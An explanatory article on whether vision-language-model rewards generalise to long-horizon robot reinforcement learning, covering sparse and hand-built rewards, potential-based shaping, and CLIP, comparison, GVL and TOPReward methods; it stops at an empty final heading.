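# How well rewards from vision-language models generalise to long-horizon tasks in reinforcement learning

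## Why long tasks are hard for sparse and hand-built rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a behaviour by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. The rules of chess determine the reward, but a robot in a kitchen has no built-in score, so researchers have usually either rewarded only the finished task or written a scoring formula by hand. More recently, they have begun to give camera images and a written description of the task to a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network trained on images or video together with text, and to compute the reward from its output. It is an open question whether these rewards stay useful over tasks of hundreds or thousands of decisions. The two older kinds of reward fail on long tasks because of fairly specific problems, which VLM rewards also have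 to overcome.

### Storing an object in a drawer

A long-horizon task needs many decisions, and usually several subtasks, before anyone can observe success. A subtask is a step with its own recognisable end. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with three subtasks, in which a robot arm has to open a drawer, place an object inside and close the drawer again. The paper chose this task because a closed drawer looks the same from outside whether or not the object is in it.

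Several times a second the robot takes in an observation (camera images, joint positions) and makes a small movement, the action. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. One run, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

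The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode has no fixed end, and it makes an early success worth more than a late one.

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) defines a sparse reward as 1 in any state where the task is complete and 0 everywhere else. A robot putting an object in a drawer therefore gets 0 until the object is inside and the drawer is closed. A hand-built reward also gives credit for progress before the task is complete, using a formula that a person writes for that one task, usually from distances and contacts.

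### When only success pays

The first difficulty is that the policy may never succeed. Suppose an untrained policy completes each subtask by luck half the time, which is generous for a robot arm. It then completes the three-part drawer task in one episode out of eight, and a ten-part task in (1/2)¹⁰, or one out of 1,024. If the chance is only one in ten per subtask, those rates fall to one in a thousand and one in ten billion. Until the first success, every episode returns zero reward, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish an episode that opened the drawer from one that waved the arm about. *RMTL* (2026) describes this situation when it calls exploration under sparse rewards unfeasible for long manipulation tasks.

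The second difficulty is that discounting shrinks distant rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward for success 500 steps away is worth about 0.0066 of its full value, and one 3,000 steps away is worth about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Some benchmarks have far longer episodes. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a task in which a humanoid robot positions a ladder, climbs it, replaces a light bulb and throws the old one away. An episode lasts 72,000 steps (24 minutes at 50 decisions a second), so at γ = 0.99 a reward at the end would be worth roughly 10⁻³¹⁴ of its full value at the start.

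The learner has to detect whether a slightly better grasp now raises the chance of success much later, and everything that happens in between adds noise to that comparison. Multiplying the reward by a large constant would make the discounted reward larger, but it wouldn't remove this noise. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.999 increases the discounted value of a reward of 1 to 0.61 at 500 steps and 0.05 at 3,000 steps, but it also adds randomness from more of the later decisions to each estimate.

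Even without discounting, a reward given only at the end of an episode credits every action equally. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, points out that such a reward doesn't show whether an action advanced the task, did nothing, or undid earlier work. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) provides evidence from outside robotics, with agents trained to operate Android phones on tasks of 14 or more actions. The baseline was GRPO, an algorithm that compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. With reward only at the end, it stopped improving after 200 training steps on the split with low-level instructions, while the same kind of training with feedback during the trajectory kept improving. Discounting is unlikely to explain the difference, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 14 steps away still keeps 87% of its value. This is a single ablation,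 run by the group whose method won, but the difference is in the expected direction.

More data does not obviously remove the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded trials. Even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, many existing algorithms levelled off well below the best possible performance. Techniques that shorten the effective horizon helped substantially. A longer horizon can also make learning harder when the number of subtasks stays the same. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) lengthened the horizon tenfold on standard tasks from ManiSkill, a simulated manipulation benchmark. PPO, a widely used algorithm for online reinforcement learning (learning from fresh trials by the policy itself), then learned markedly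 more slowly than a variant that received occasional guidance from a pretrained teacher.

Sparse rewards can still be useful, depending largely on where training starts. Most current robot work begins with behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy recorded demonstrations. If the cloned policy already succeeds occasionally, a sparse reward has something to reinforce. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 31.5% success for cloning on ten simulated tasks, 79.9% after reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, and 81.0% with its VLM-based reward. In simulation, the VLM-based reward mostly made training faster, taking 395 practice episodes to reach 80% of the final success rate, against 560 with the sparse reward. On eight real tasks, it reached 95.2% success, against 68.0% with the sparse reward. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a cloned policy started at 7.8%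 success and was at 6.8% after sparse-reward training. The robots, algorithms and budgets differ too much for a strict comparison, but sparse rewards seem to help least when the starting policy is weak and the task is long.

### Rewards written by hand

The traditional remedy is to reward intermediate steps. *ManiSkill* (2021) uses a three-stage reward formula for opening a drawer. The robot first earns reward for bringing its gripper close to the handle. Once the gripper is close enough, the reward depends on how far the drawer has opened. When the drawer is open, the formula subtracts reward for any remaining motion, so that the scene comes to rest.

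To extend this reward to storing an object in the drawer, a designer must add terms for reaching the object, gripping it, moving it over the drawer, letting go and closing the drawer. The earlier term rewards opening the drawer, so unless the designer switches it off at the right moment, the robot loses reward for every centimetre it closes the drawer. The formula therefore needs a reliable test of which subtask is under way, and each new subtask adds another test and its own weights.

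Writing a reward by hand takes considerable work even for short tasks. Mu and colleagues count over 100 lines of code and ten candidate terms in the human-engineered reward for opening a cabinet door. *HumanoidBench* (2024) has a cabinet task with several subtasks, and the reward for the first gives weight 0.2 to the robot's stability and 0.8 to how far a sliding door has opened. Completing subtask *i* brings a bonus of 100 × *i*, and completing them all brings 1,000. If the stability score is at most 1, the reward for the first subtask is at most 1 per step, so holding the door almost open for a hundred steps yields about as much reward as the bonus for opening it fully. A designer who doubles the time limit may therefore have to retune the bonuses.

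A second failure is the local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves although a very different behaviour would earn more. *Reparameterized Policy Learning for Multimodal Trajectory Optimization* (2023) gives the example of a two-door cabinet. The robot earns some reward for reaching the nearest handle and more for opening the right-hand door, which is the only door that counts as success. The nearest handle is typically the left-hand one, so the reward leads the robot to the wrong side. In the drawer task, a reward term for the distance between the object and the drawer's interior could lead the robot to press the object against the front of the closed drawer, where it is a few centimetres from its target but cannot get in.

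An early example of a reward loop comes from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, because each lap brought it towards the goal again and earned the reward again. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis on reward design, uses this case to introduce the theorem that the next part of this section derives. Similarly, a robot that is rewarded for opening a drawer but not penalised for closing it can open and close the drawer repeatedly until time runs out.

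The last obstacle is measuring the variables that the reward depends on. Hand-built rewards usually read exact values from a simulator, such as the drawer's joint position or the object's coordinates, but real robots have cameras and a few force sensors. Zhang and colleagues note that in real settings the relevant variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. In the light-bulb benchmark, for example, the simulator keeps a flag for whether a bulb is seated in the socket. Bushuyeu and colleagues make that flag available only in the privileged mode, because no sensor can distinguish a bulb that the socket holds from one merely resting in the same position.

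The reward in *Fiatlux* shows how much care a long task demands. Four progress terms can contribute up to 5, 10, 5 and 10 points, and completion bonuses add another 25, so a perfect run scores 55 before penalties. Each bonus is given only once, on the first step at which its condition holds; otherwise the robot could earn more by standing beside a correctly seated bulb than by finishing. Progress terms score the change in distance to the target. For carrying the bulb, Bushuyeu and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding each new best distance, because a robot could bring the bulb almost to the crate, drop it there and keep nearly all the credit. They do use a best-so-far rule for climbing height, where a separate penalty covers falls. The reasoning is sound, but it is unknown whether this reward can teach the task, because the results cover only a policy that stands still, a random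 one, a pretrained robot model used without further training, and human operators.

### The shaping theorem

Both the bicycle and the bulb raise a general question: which extra rewards can one add without changing what counts as the best behaviour? Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered it for Markov decision processes. In such a process the chances of the next state s′ depend only on the present state s and the action a, and a function R gives the reward. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Ng and colleagues call it the potential. Now add to the original reward the term

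F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. This is potential-based shaping.

The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Along an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Set the potential of every terminal state to zero, or let the episode run on for ever with a bounded Φ and γ below 1, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy has no influence on that number. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. Shaping then gives

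Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add the corollary that an action's advantage (its Q-value minus the state's value) does not change. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop of states must sum to zero. Under this rule, the bicycle would lose on the far side of the circle whatever shaping reward it had gained on the near side.

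*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy appear optimal.

If shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it can help only by changing how the agent learns. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning by providing better starting values, but the learner has to correct a bad one through experience.

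The theorem therefore protects against loops and other detours that even a fully trained policy would still take. Real training stops long before that point. If Φ rises while the robot is dropping the object, the shaping term rewards the drop, and the policy may spend its whole training budget unlearning it. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shapes a sparse reward with a VLM's progress estimates and sets the potential to zero at terminal states, as the theorem requires. It still treats false progress during setbacks (events that undo progress) as the main danger, because false progress rewards the actions that caused the setback.

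The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the reward to which shaping is added is correct. Tan and colleagues want their robot to practise without a person watching, so they count a task as complete when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. If the model assigns 0.96 to a drawer left ajar, the robot receives the full success reward, and even correctly formed shaping preserves the optimal policy for the wrong task.

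The cancelling sum also means that all failed episodes from the same starting state have the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), however close they came to succeeding. An algorithm that compares only the total returns of whole episodes, as basic GRPO does, therefore learns nothing from a batch of failures, though one that evaluates individual steps can still use the shaping terms. *Tev* (2026), which trains software agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up invariance so that partial progress counts. It keeps a weaker guarantee that any run which passes the task's tests outscores any run which fails them. This is a sensible trade when successes are too rare to learn from, but it makes the accuracy of the progress measure more important, since a policy can now raise its return by increasing its progress score alone.

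### What a vision-language model can supply

A potential for storing an object in a drawer should rise when the drawer opens, rise again when the object goes in, and fall if the object drops out. Writing it by hand again requires stage tests and simulator variables. A person could easily score the video by eye, so researchers turned to models that relate images to words.

Most current VLMs convert an image into a list of vectors and feed them, along with the text of a question, into a language model, which outputs a text answer or a probability for each possible next word. An older design, best known from CLIP, encodes the image and a sentence separately and measures how similar the two vectors are. Either kind can produce a score without access to a simulator's internal state, but the score may not be informative. *RMTL* points out that a single description of the goal can give a nearly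 flat reward over much of a long task, because the necessary early states barely resemble the final one. Used as a potential for reward shaping, such a reward gives the agent little guidance over that part of the task.

The output can take several forms. Imagine the arm holding the object above the open drawer.

- A success judgement answers whether the task is complete. Here the answer is no, or a low probability. Used as a yes-or-no reward, this is a sparse reward again. It saves the cost of a human judge and leaves the exploration problem as it was.
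- A progress score estimates how much of the task is complete, between 0 and 1. It might be 0.5 at this moment. Zhang and colleagues find this kind of single number for each state to be the most common output, and warn that its meaning depends on calibration.
- A change in progress compares two images, say before and after the object moved over the drawer, and might be +0.1. This suits reinforcement learning, which evaluates actions, but small errors accumulate. A bias of 0.001 per step amounts to 0.5 over 500 steps, half the entire scale.
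- A ranking states only which of two images or videos shows more progress. Such comparisons are easier to obtain than calibrated scores, and a further model has to convert them into a reward.

A single model can provide several kinds of reward signal. *Large Reward Models* (2026) specialises a VLM to give progress estimates, completion judgements and comparisons over time. Some systems also have a model write the reward as program code. This code generally reads simulator variables, so in the real world it has the same limits as a hand-built reward.

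Researchers use the reward signal in three ways, and the choice matters as much as the signal's form. In online reinforcement learning, the reward model scores fresh behaviour while the policy is changing, which requires many scores. Chen and colleagues, for example, allow 200,000 steps for each simulated task and query their reward at each one. Zhang and colleagues list the slowness of large VLMs among the main obstacles to this use. In offline reinforcement learning, the model labels a fixed set of recorded trials once, and the policy learns from the labels. The third use is behaviour cloning in which the reward only changes how much each demonstration counts. *PALM* (2026) describes earlier work that gives more weight to demonstrations that yield more progress. *Large Reward Models* applied progress-weighted cloning to four real tasks on two robot platforms and improved on ordinary fine-tuning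 in all four. It also used its rewards for PPO in simulation.

An error in the reward model can do more harm in online learning than when the model is used to weight demonstrations. Overrating a clumsy demonstration makes a cloned policy slightly clumsier, but overrating a posture that the robot can reach at will can lead online learning to drive the policy towards that posture repeatedly. Exploiting errors in the reward to raise it without doing the task is known as reward hacking. A good result with weighted demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the same model can guide online learning. Zhang and colleagues also caution that better policy performance does not by itself show that a reward measures progress faithfully, since the policy architecture, exploration and resets also affect performance.

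### Paying for position or for movement

Suppose a progress score is perfectly accurate. An open drawer scores 0.3, an open drawer with the object inside 0.7, an almost closed drawer with the object inside 0.9, and the finished task 1. Rewarding the robot with this score at every step is still risky, as the arithmetic shows.

Suppose an episode lasts at most 500 steps and ends early on success, with no extra bonus and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. After 100 steps, the robot has almost closed the drawer. It can finish with one more push or hold still for the remaining 400 steps. The table shows the return from that point under three ways of turning the same score into a reward.

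| Reward at each step | Finish with the next push | Hold still until time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself, Φ(s′) | 1.0 | 88.4 |
| The plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sparse success reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the end | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The figure 88.4 is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) / 0.01. Finishing would need a bonus of more than 87 to match lingering. This effect depends on the episode ending at success, because if the robot could stay in the finished state and keep collecting 1 per step, finishing would be better.

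Chen and colleagues use these settings (the score as reward, a cap of 500 steps, γ = 0.99 and no terminal bonus), and they acknowledge that their rule can favour a long, high-scoring, unfinished execution over early completion. Their policies nevertheless improved well beyond cloning. A plausible explanation is that a policy which starts from demonstrations already tends to finish, and limited training does not give it time to learn that delaying completion can earn more reward. If so, the improvement depended on luck and limited training, and I would expect it to become less reliable as training runs get longer.

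Rewarding changes in the score also deals with failed attempts. Suppose the robot places the object in the drawer, knocks it out again and puts it back. The score goes from 0.3 to 0.7, back to 0.3, and up to 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the rewards are +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4, which sum to 0.4, the same as for a clean placement. If the reward were the score itself, a mishap that adds twenty steps, each scoring at least 0.3, would add at least 6 to the total. If the designer rewards increases without penalising decreases, the robot gets 0.8 for the clumsy version and can get more by knocking the object out again. *Reward-Zero* (2026) clips negative changes to zero in one term of its reward to strengthen the pull towards the goal in the final phase, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

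The second row of the table hides a subtler trap. Tan and colleagues show that under discounting the plain change does not cancel completely. Summed over an endless episode it gives

(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …] − Φ(s₀),

which is the discounted score at every step once more, scaled down. A policy can therefore profit from settling in a safe high-scoring state when the final move is risky. In the drawer task, let a hard push close the drawer with probability p and otherwise throw it open and the object out, with no time left for another attempt. The push gains 0.1 or loses 0.6, so under the plain change it pays only if p exceeds 86%. A success reward of 1 on top lowers the threshold to 35%. With the full shaping term and zero potential at the end, holding still is worth −0.9 and pushing is worth p − 0.9, and any chance of success makes the push worthwhile.

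Tan and colleagues found that removing the policy-invariant form cut average success on three real tasks from 85.0% to 41.3%. They observed the robot reaching good-enough states and stopping there. This result is the most direct evidence that the choice between these formulas matters in practice, although it comes from one system and few tasks. The score in this example was accurate throughout, so better vision would not have helped.

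### Four meanings of "generalise"

Claims that a generated reward generalises can refer to quite different things, and a model may manage one of them while failing at another.

Generalisation most often means transfer to new tasks. For example, a reward model trained on videos of drawers, cups and blocks might score towel folding, a task held out of its training data. If the model uses no examples of that task, the transfer is zero-shot. New tasks also vary in how much they differ from the training tasks. Mu and colleagues test new objects within a family of tasks that share one success condition, such as opening cabinet doors of many shapes, which is a smaller step than going from doors to towels. Tan and colleagues found that their broadly trained model needed one demonstration of the new task to work well. Without it, average success on the three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%.

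A reward model that transfers to new tasks may not transfer to longer ones. For example, it may score opening, placing and closing correctly in separate ten-second clips but misjudge progress when the robot has to store six objects in three drawers. The images are familiar, but the same image now occurs at several points in the task and should receive a different score each time. *Grana* (2026) notes that general-purpose reward models have shown broad transfer across tasks, while transfer from training on short tasks to long ones remains underexplored.

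A reward may also have to work with a new embodiment (the robot's body, gripper and cameras) or in a new scene, where the task is the same but looks different. Mu and colleagues see this as an advantage of rewards over policies. Commands for a two-finger gripper don't work on a three-finger one, but a reward for approaching, grasping and moving an object could work for both. A reward that depends on images can still become inaccurate if the camera angle changes or a hand blocks the view of a drawer.

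Finally, a reward must stay accurate in states that only a learning policy reaches. Demonstrations show people opening drawers properly. A policy in training can push the object under the drawer, close the drawer on its own gripper, or learn to close it empty because the resulting image looks like success. Zhang and colleagues call imperfect and non-monotonic execution the most demanding test of robustness, and Tan and colleagues warn that exploration inevitably reaches states where a reward model may give spuriously high scores. Passing the other tests gives little assurance here, because training steers the policy towards high-scoring states rather than sampling states at random.

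Experiments often combine several kinds of transfer. The 18 test tasks in *RoboLongR* are long and absent from the reward's initial training data, and the policy explores them while it is still learning. A low success rate on them could therefore come from a failure of any of the three kinds of transfer.

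## The view that a general vision-language model can score the task without further training

Using a general-purpose VLM without further training avoids the problem of transfer from training tasks to new ones, because there are no training tasks. Nobody has tuned the model to reward drawer tasks in particular, so drawer tasks and towel tasks are equally new to it as reward problems, but its training data contain plenty of images and text about both. Supporters of this view think that the model's general knowledge is enough, and that a robotics group only needs a good way to turn its output into a number.

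The practical case for this view is strong. A reward model trained on robot data needs labelled videos of failures as well as successes, and Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *D&A* that such videos are hard to obtain. They add that only the smaller open models can be trained this way, and that researchers have to repeat the training for each one. A method that consists only of a prompt can be used with a new commercial model as soon as it comes out, and should improve as the models do.

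A written description also suits tasks whose reward is hard to express as a formula. A hand-built reward for folding cloth has to track many points on the fabric, whereas the instruction takes one sentence. Occasionally the description even works better than an existing formula. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to sweep a cube into a hole, using a VLM's judgements of which images came closer to the goal. The policy did better than one trained on the same kind of judgements computed from the benchmark's hand-built reward. They suspect this is because the hand-built reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require.

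### From a sentence to a reward with CLIP

Early versions of this idea used CLIP, which learned from captioned images to map an image and its caption to vectors that point in similar directions. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP to reward a simulated humanoid robot.

1. The text encoder converts the goal, for example "a humanoid robot kneeling", into a vector. Scaled to length 1, this vector is g, and it stays the same throughout training.
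2. At each step, the simulator renders an image of the robot and the image encoder converts it into a vector of the same size. Scaled to length 1, this is s.
3. The reward is the cosine similarity, meaning the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product s · g.
4. An optional correction uses a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", with the scaled vector b. It moves s part of the way towards its projection on the line through b and g before comparing it with g.

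With the correction, the reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where α sets the strength. At α = 0 this is the plain cosine similarity again, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. The colour of the floor then mostly stops affecting the reward, but so does any relevant detail that this line happens to miss. Rocamonde and colleagues found most intermediate values better than either extreme.

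A threshold can turn the similarity into a success judgement. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, first compared the image with the descriptions of other goals in the same environment. For goal l they computed

p = exp(s · g_l / τ) / Σ exp(s · g_l′ / τ),

where the sum runs over the goal and its alternatives, and the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences count. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with "lift the mug" and 0.28 with the only alternative, "lift the book". At τ = 0.01, p is 0.88 for the mug, so a threshold of 0.8 would give the reward. The result depends on the list of alternatives. If the robot has knocked the mug over and no sentence on the list describes that, "lift the mug" may still be the closest match and get a high p.

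### Goals visible in a single frame

Rocamonde and colleagues trained policies from scratch on eight poses, for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps. One author watched the results and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and crossing the arms. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

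The failures were mostly visual. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg is a possible exception, because the humanoid's round feet may make it physically impossible. The simulation's appearance also affected success. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of episodes with the original colours and camera. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it further to 100%.

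They also compared four CLIP models on kneeling. Training with rewards from the largest model gave a 100% success rate, and training with the other three gave 0%, although agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size. Better models clearly helped, but the reward's accuracy was a poor guide to the point at which a policy would start to learn from it.

All of these goals are poses that a single frame can show, so the reward model needs no information about earlier events and never has to distinguish between two moments that look alike. Holding still in a high-scoring state, which was a fault in the drawer task, is the goal here. The experiment also hardly tested credit assignment over long delays, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away kept only 0.6% of its value.

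The reward works less well for manipulation, even when the task is short. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the cosine reward along an expert's trajectory and finds that it only partly tracks the expert's progress. *RMTL* warns that the similarity can be nearly flat on tasks with several steps. Rocamonde and colleagues themselves expected a wrong reward to be more likely when a task is hard to describe in one prompt, and recommended specifying complex tasks in several steps.

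Baumli and colleagues used tasks somewhat closer to everyday ones. They trained policies from scratch, without access to the true reward, to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android device. As training raised the CLIP reward, true success on goals held out from training rose too. A gap remained between the two, but no reward hacking appeared within the training budget. Across CLIP models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger models gave more accurate rewards and better policies. The wording of prompts also had a large effect. Prompts that described the finished screen worked better than prompts beginning with "Open", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what an image shows.

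None of these goals needs more than about two subtasks, so the agent had some early successes to learn from even with a sparse, thresholded reward. In this set-up the episode ends as soon as the reward is 1, so a single false positive ends an unfinished attempt as a success, and longer episodes give more chances for one to occur. If one unsuccessful frame in a thousand passed the threshold and these errors were independent, about 10% of unsuccessful 100-step episodes would end this way, and 95% of 3,000-step episodes. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors cluster and the true increase would be smaller, but a threshold that works on short episodes may still be too lenient for long ones.

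### Asking which of two images is better

Wang and colleagues avoided absolute scores by asking a VLM to compare. Their method trains the policy and a reward model together:

- The policy practises, and the system stores images of what happens.
- The system picks random pairs of these images and sends each pair to a VLM with the goal description. The VLM first describes and compares the images in free text. A second prompt then extracts a label saying that the first image is better, that the second is better, or that there is no clear difference. The method discards pairs of the last kind.
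- A small neural network learns to assign each image a reward r that agrees with the labels.
- The system recalculates the rewards of all stored experience with the updated network, and the policy continues training.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores. It sets the probability that image B is better than image A to

P(B better than A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

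If B's reward is higher by 2, the probability that B is preferred is 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the VLM's labels as probable as possible. The small network then scores every step, which avoids calling a slow VLM each time. Labelling still requires VLM calls, with a budget of up to 20,000 comparisons for each robot-arm task.

Wang and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. Their method beat every other way they tested of getting a reward from a pretrained model, and on six of the seven tasks it did at least as well as training on comparisons computed from the benchmark's true reward. The CLIP reward solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. Asking the VLM for a score between 0 and 1 also did worse than their method. For the drawer, most of these scores were 0, so a network trained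 on them learned to output 0 everywhere.

The tasks were short, and the set-up made them easier to judge. In the robot-arm tasks, the gripper started near the object, and the simulator made the robot transparent in the images so it would not distract the VLM. Labels were more often right than wrong on every task, but accuracy fell as the difference in progress between the two images shrank.

Comparing single images cannot work for the whole drawer task because the closed drawer hides whether the object is inside. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) compares short segments instead, showing the VLM the first, middle and last frame of each. This helps if one of the three frames shows the object going in. Wang and colleagues left longer tasks to future work and suggested dividing them into subtasks and using their method on each.

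### Shuffling the video

Comparisons between images don't give a progress score for a whole video. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) found that when a VLM is shown the frames in order and asked how complete the task is at each one, its scores tend to rise steadily for every video, good or bad. The paper's explanation is that the model can use frame order as a shortcut, since later frames usually show more progress.

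Generative Value Learning (GVL) removes the shortcut by shuffling the frames. It takes 30 frames from the video, keeps the first as a reference and puts the others in random order. The VLM then gives a completion percentage for each frame in turn, with all the frames and its earlier answers as context. The reference frame is necessary because many robot videos look equally plausible in reverse. Showing all the frames together also improves the score. On RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, GVL scored 0.74 on the order metric explained below, while prompting with one frame at a time scored −0.08 on a subset of the same data. However, GVL needs the complete video, so it can only assign rewards after an episode has ended.

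Most of the evidence for GVL comes from scoring recorded videos of more than 300 real tasks. The hardest set had 250 two-armed tabletop tasks, such as taking three gears off a board one after another, which were considerably longer and more intricate than those in the public datasets. GVL's median score on this set was only 0.12. Adding one solved example of the same task to the prompt raised it to 0.37, but that is no longer zero-shot. These tasks also involve finer movements and objects that are hard to see from above, so it is unclear how much of the low score comes from their length.

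Ma and colleagues also trained policies on seven real two-armed tasks, using progress scores from a model given one example in its prompt. They used behaviour cloning and weighted each recorded action by exp(τ(v′ − v)), where v and v′ are the progress scores before and after the action. The weighting raised success on four tasks, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on two. Average success rose from about 54% to 57%, a small gain given only ten trials per task. The two tasks that got worse were opening a drawer and removing the gears, where success fell from 7 out of 10 to 4.67. These tasks also had the lowest order scores. Ma and colleagues blame the overhead camera, which did not show enough detail.

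### What the order metric measures

The score behind these results is the value-order correlation. It takes the progress scores that a model gives to the frames of a video, ranks them from lowest to highest, and compares this ranking with the order in which the frames occurred. For n frames without ties, the usual formula for such a rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a frame's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the scores rise from each frame to the next, and −1 that they always fall.

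The metric is convenient because it needs no labels, but it assumes that each frame is closer to the goal than the one before. This holds in a smooth expert video, where a good model should score near 1, but not when the robot has to retry. Suppose eight frames show the robot opening the drawer, placing the object, knocking it out while half closing the drawer, and then recovering and finishing. The true progress might be 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. A model that reports these values scores 0.88. If the robot instead undoes its work after the fourth frame, with true progress of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a perfect model scores −0.02. A model that ignores the images and adds a little progress every second scores 1 on both videos.

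Ma and colleagues used a low correlation as a sign of a failed or poor-quality video. In simulation, this test correctly classified 71% of episodes as successes or failures. But a low value can come from a bad model as well as a bad video. Ma and colleagues also say that the metric suits tasks whose frames have one correct order, which excludes wiping and stirring. Long tasks are more likely to include retries and scenes that look the same at different stages, so a high correlation on expert videos is weak evidence that a reward will work for them.

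### The probability of "True"

GVL works much better with commercial models than with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, thought that the open models understood the videos well enough but were bad at writing down numbers. Their method therefore gives the model the video up to time t, followed by a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and has it decide whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True":

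r(t) = log P("True" | video up to t, instruction).

Repeating this for longer and longer parts of the video gives a curve. Unlike GVL, this method never uses later frames, so in principle it could supply rewards during an episode.

On 497 successful episodes from 113 real tasks, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached an order correlation of 0.94. GVL reached 0.32 with the same model. This supports the idea that the method of extracting the score had limited the open model's performance. But because every episode was a success, the clock from the previous example would have scored even higher. Chen, Harrison and colleagues caution that the metric alone cannot show that a model uses the instruction, and they also report other measures, including the average error against human-marked progress (0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1).

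They used the reward to train policies on six real-world tasks with one robot arm, again by weighting demonstrations. In the best case, success rose from 7 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. If the reward falls after an action, that action still gets a small positive weight, so the policy copies it a little. Like other results from weighted cloning, these are weak evidence about online learning.

The tests of these five methods differ in both length and purpose:

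| Method | Tasks | Use of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity (Rocamonde and colleagues) | Humanoid poses, 100 steps per episode | Policies trained online from scratch |
| CLIP with a threshold (Baumli and colleagues) | Finding, lifting and placing objects; opening apps | Policies trained online from scratch |
| Image comparisons (Wang and colleagues) | Seven short simulated tasks, mostly with one subtask | Policies trained online from scratch |
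| GVL (Ma and colleagues) | Over 300 real tasks, some with several subtasks, at 30 frames per video | Mostly scoring videos; weighted cloning on seven real tasks |
| TOPReward (Chen, Harrison and colleagues) | 113 real tasks in the main test, some with several subtasks | Mostly scoring videos; weighted cloning on six real tasks |

The methods that trained policies online used short tasks, and those tested on longer tasks mainly scored recordings. The original experiments therefore provide little evidence that these rewards can train policies online on long tasks.

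### Whether larger models solve the problem

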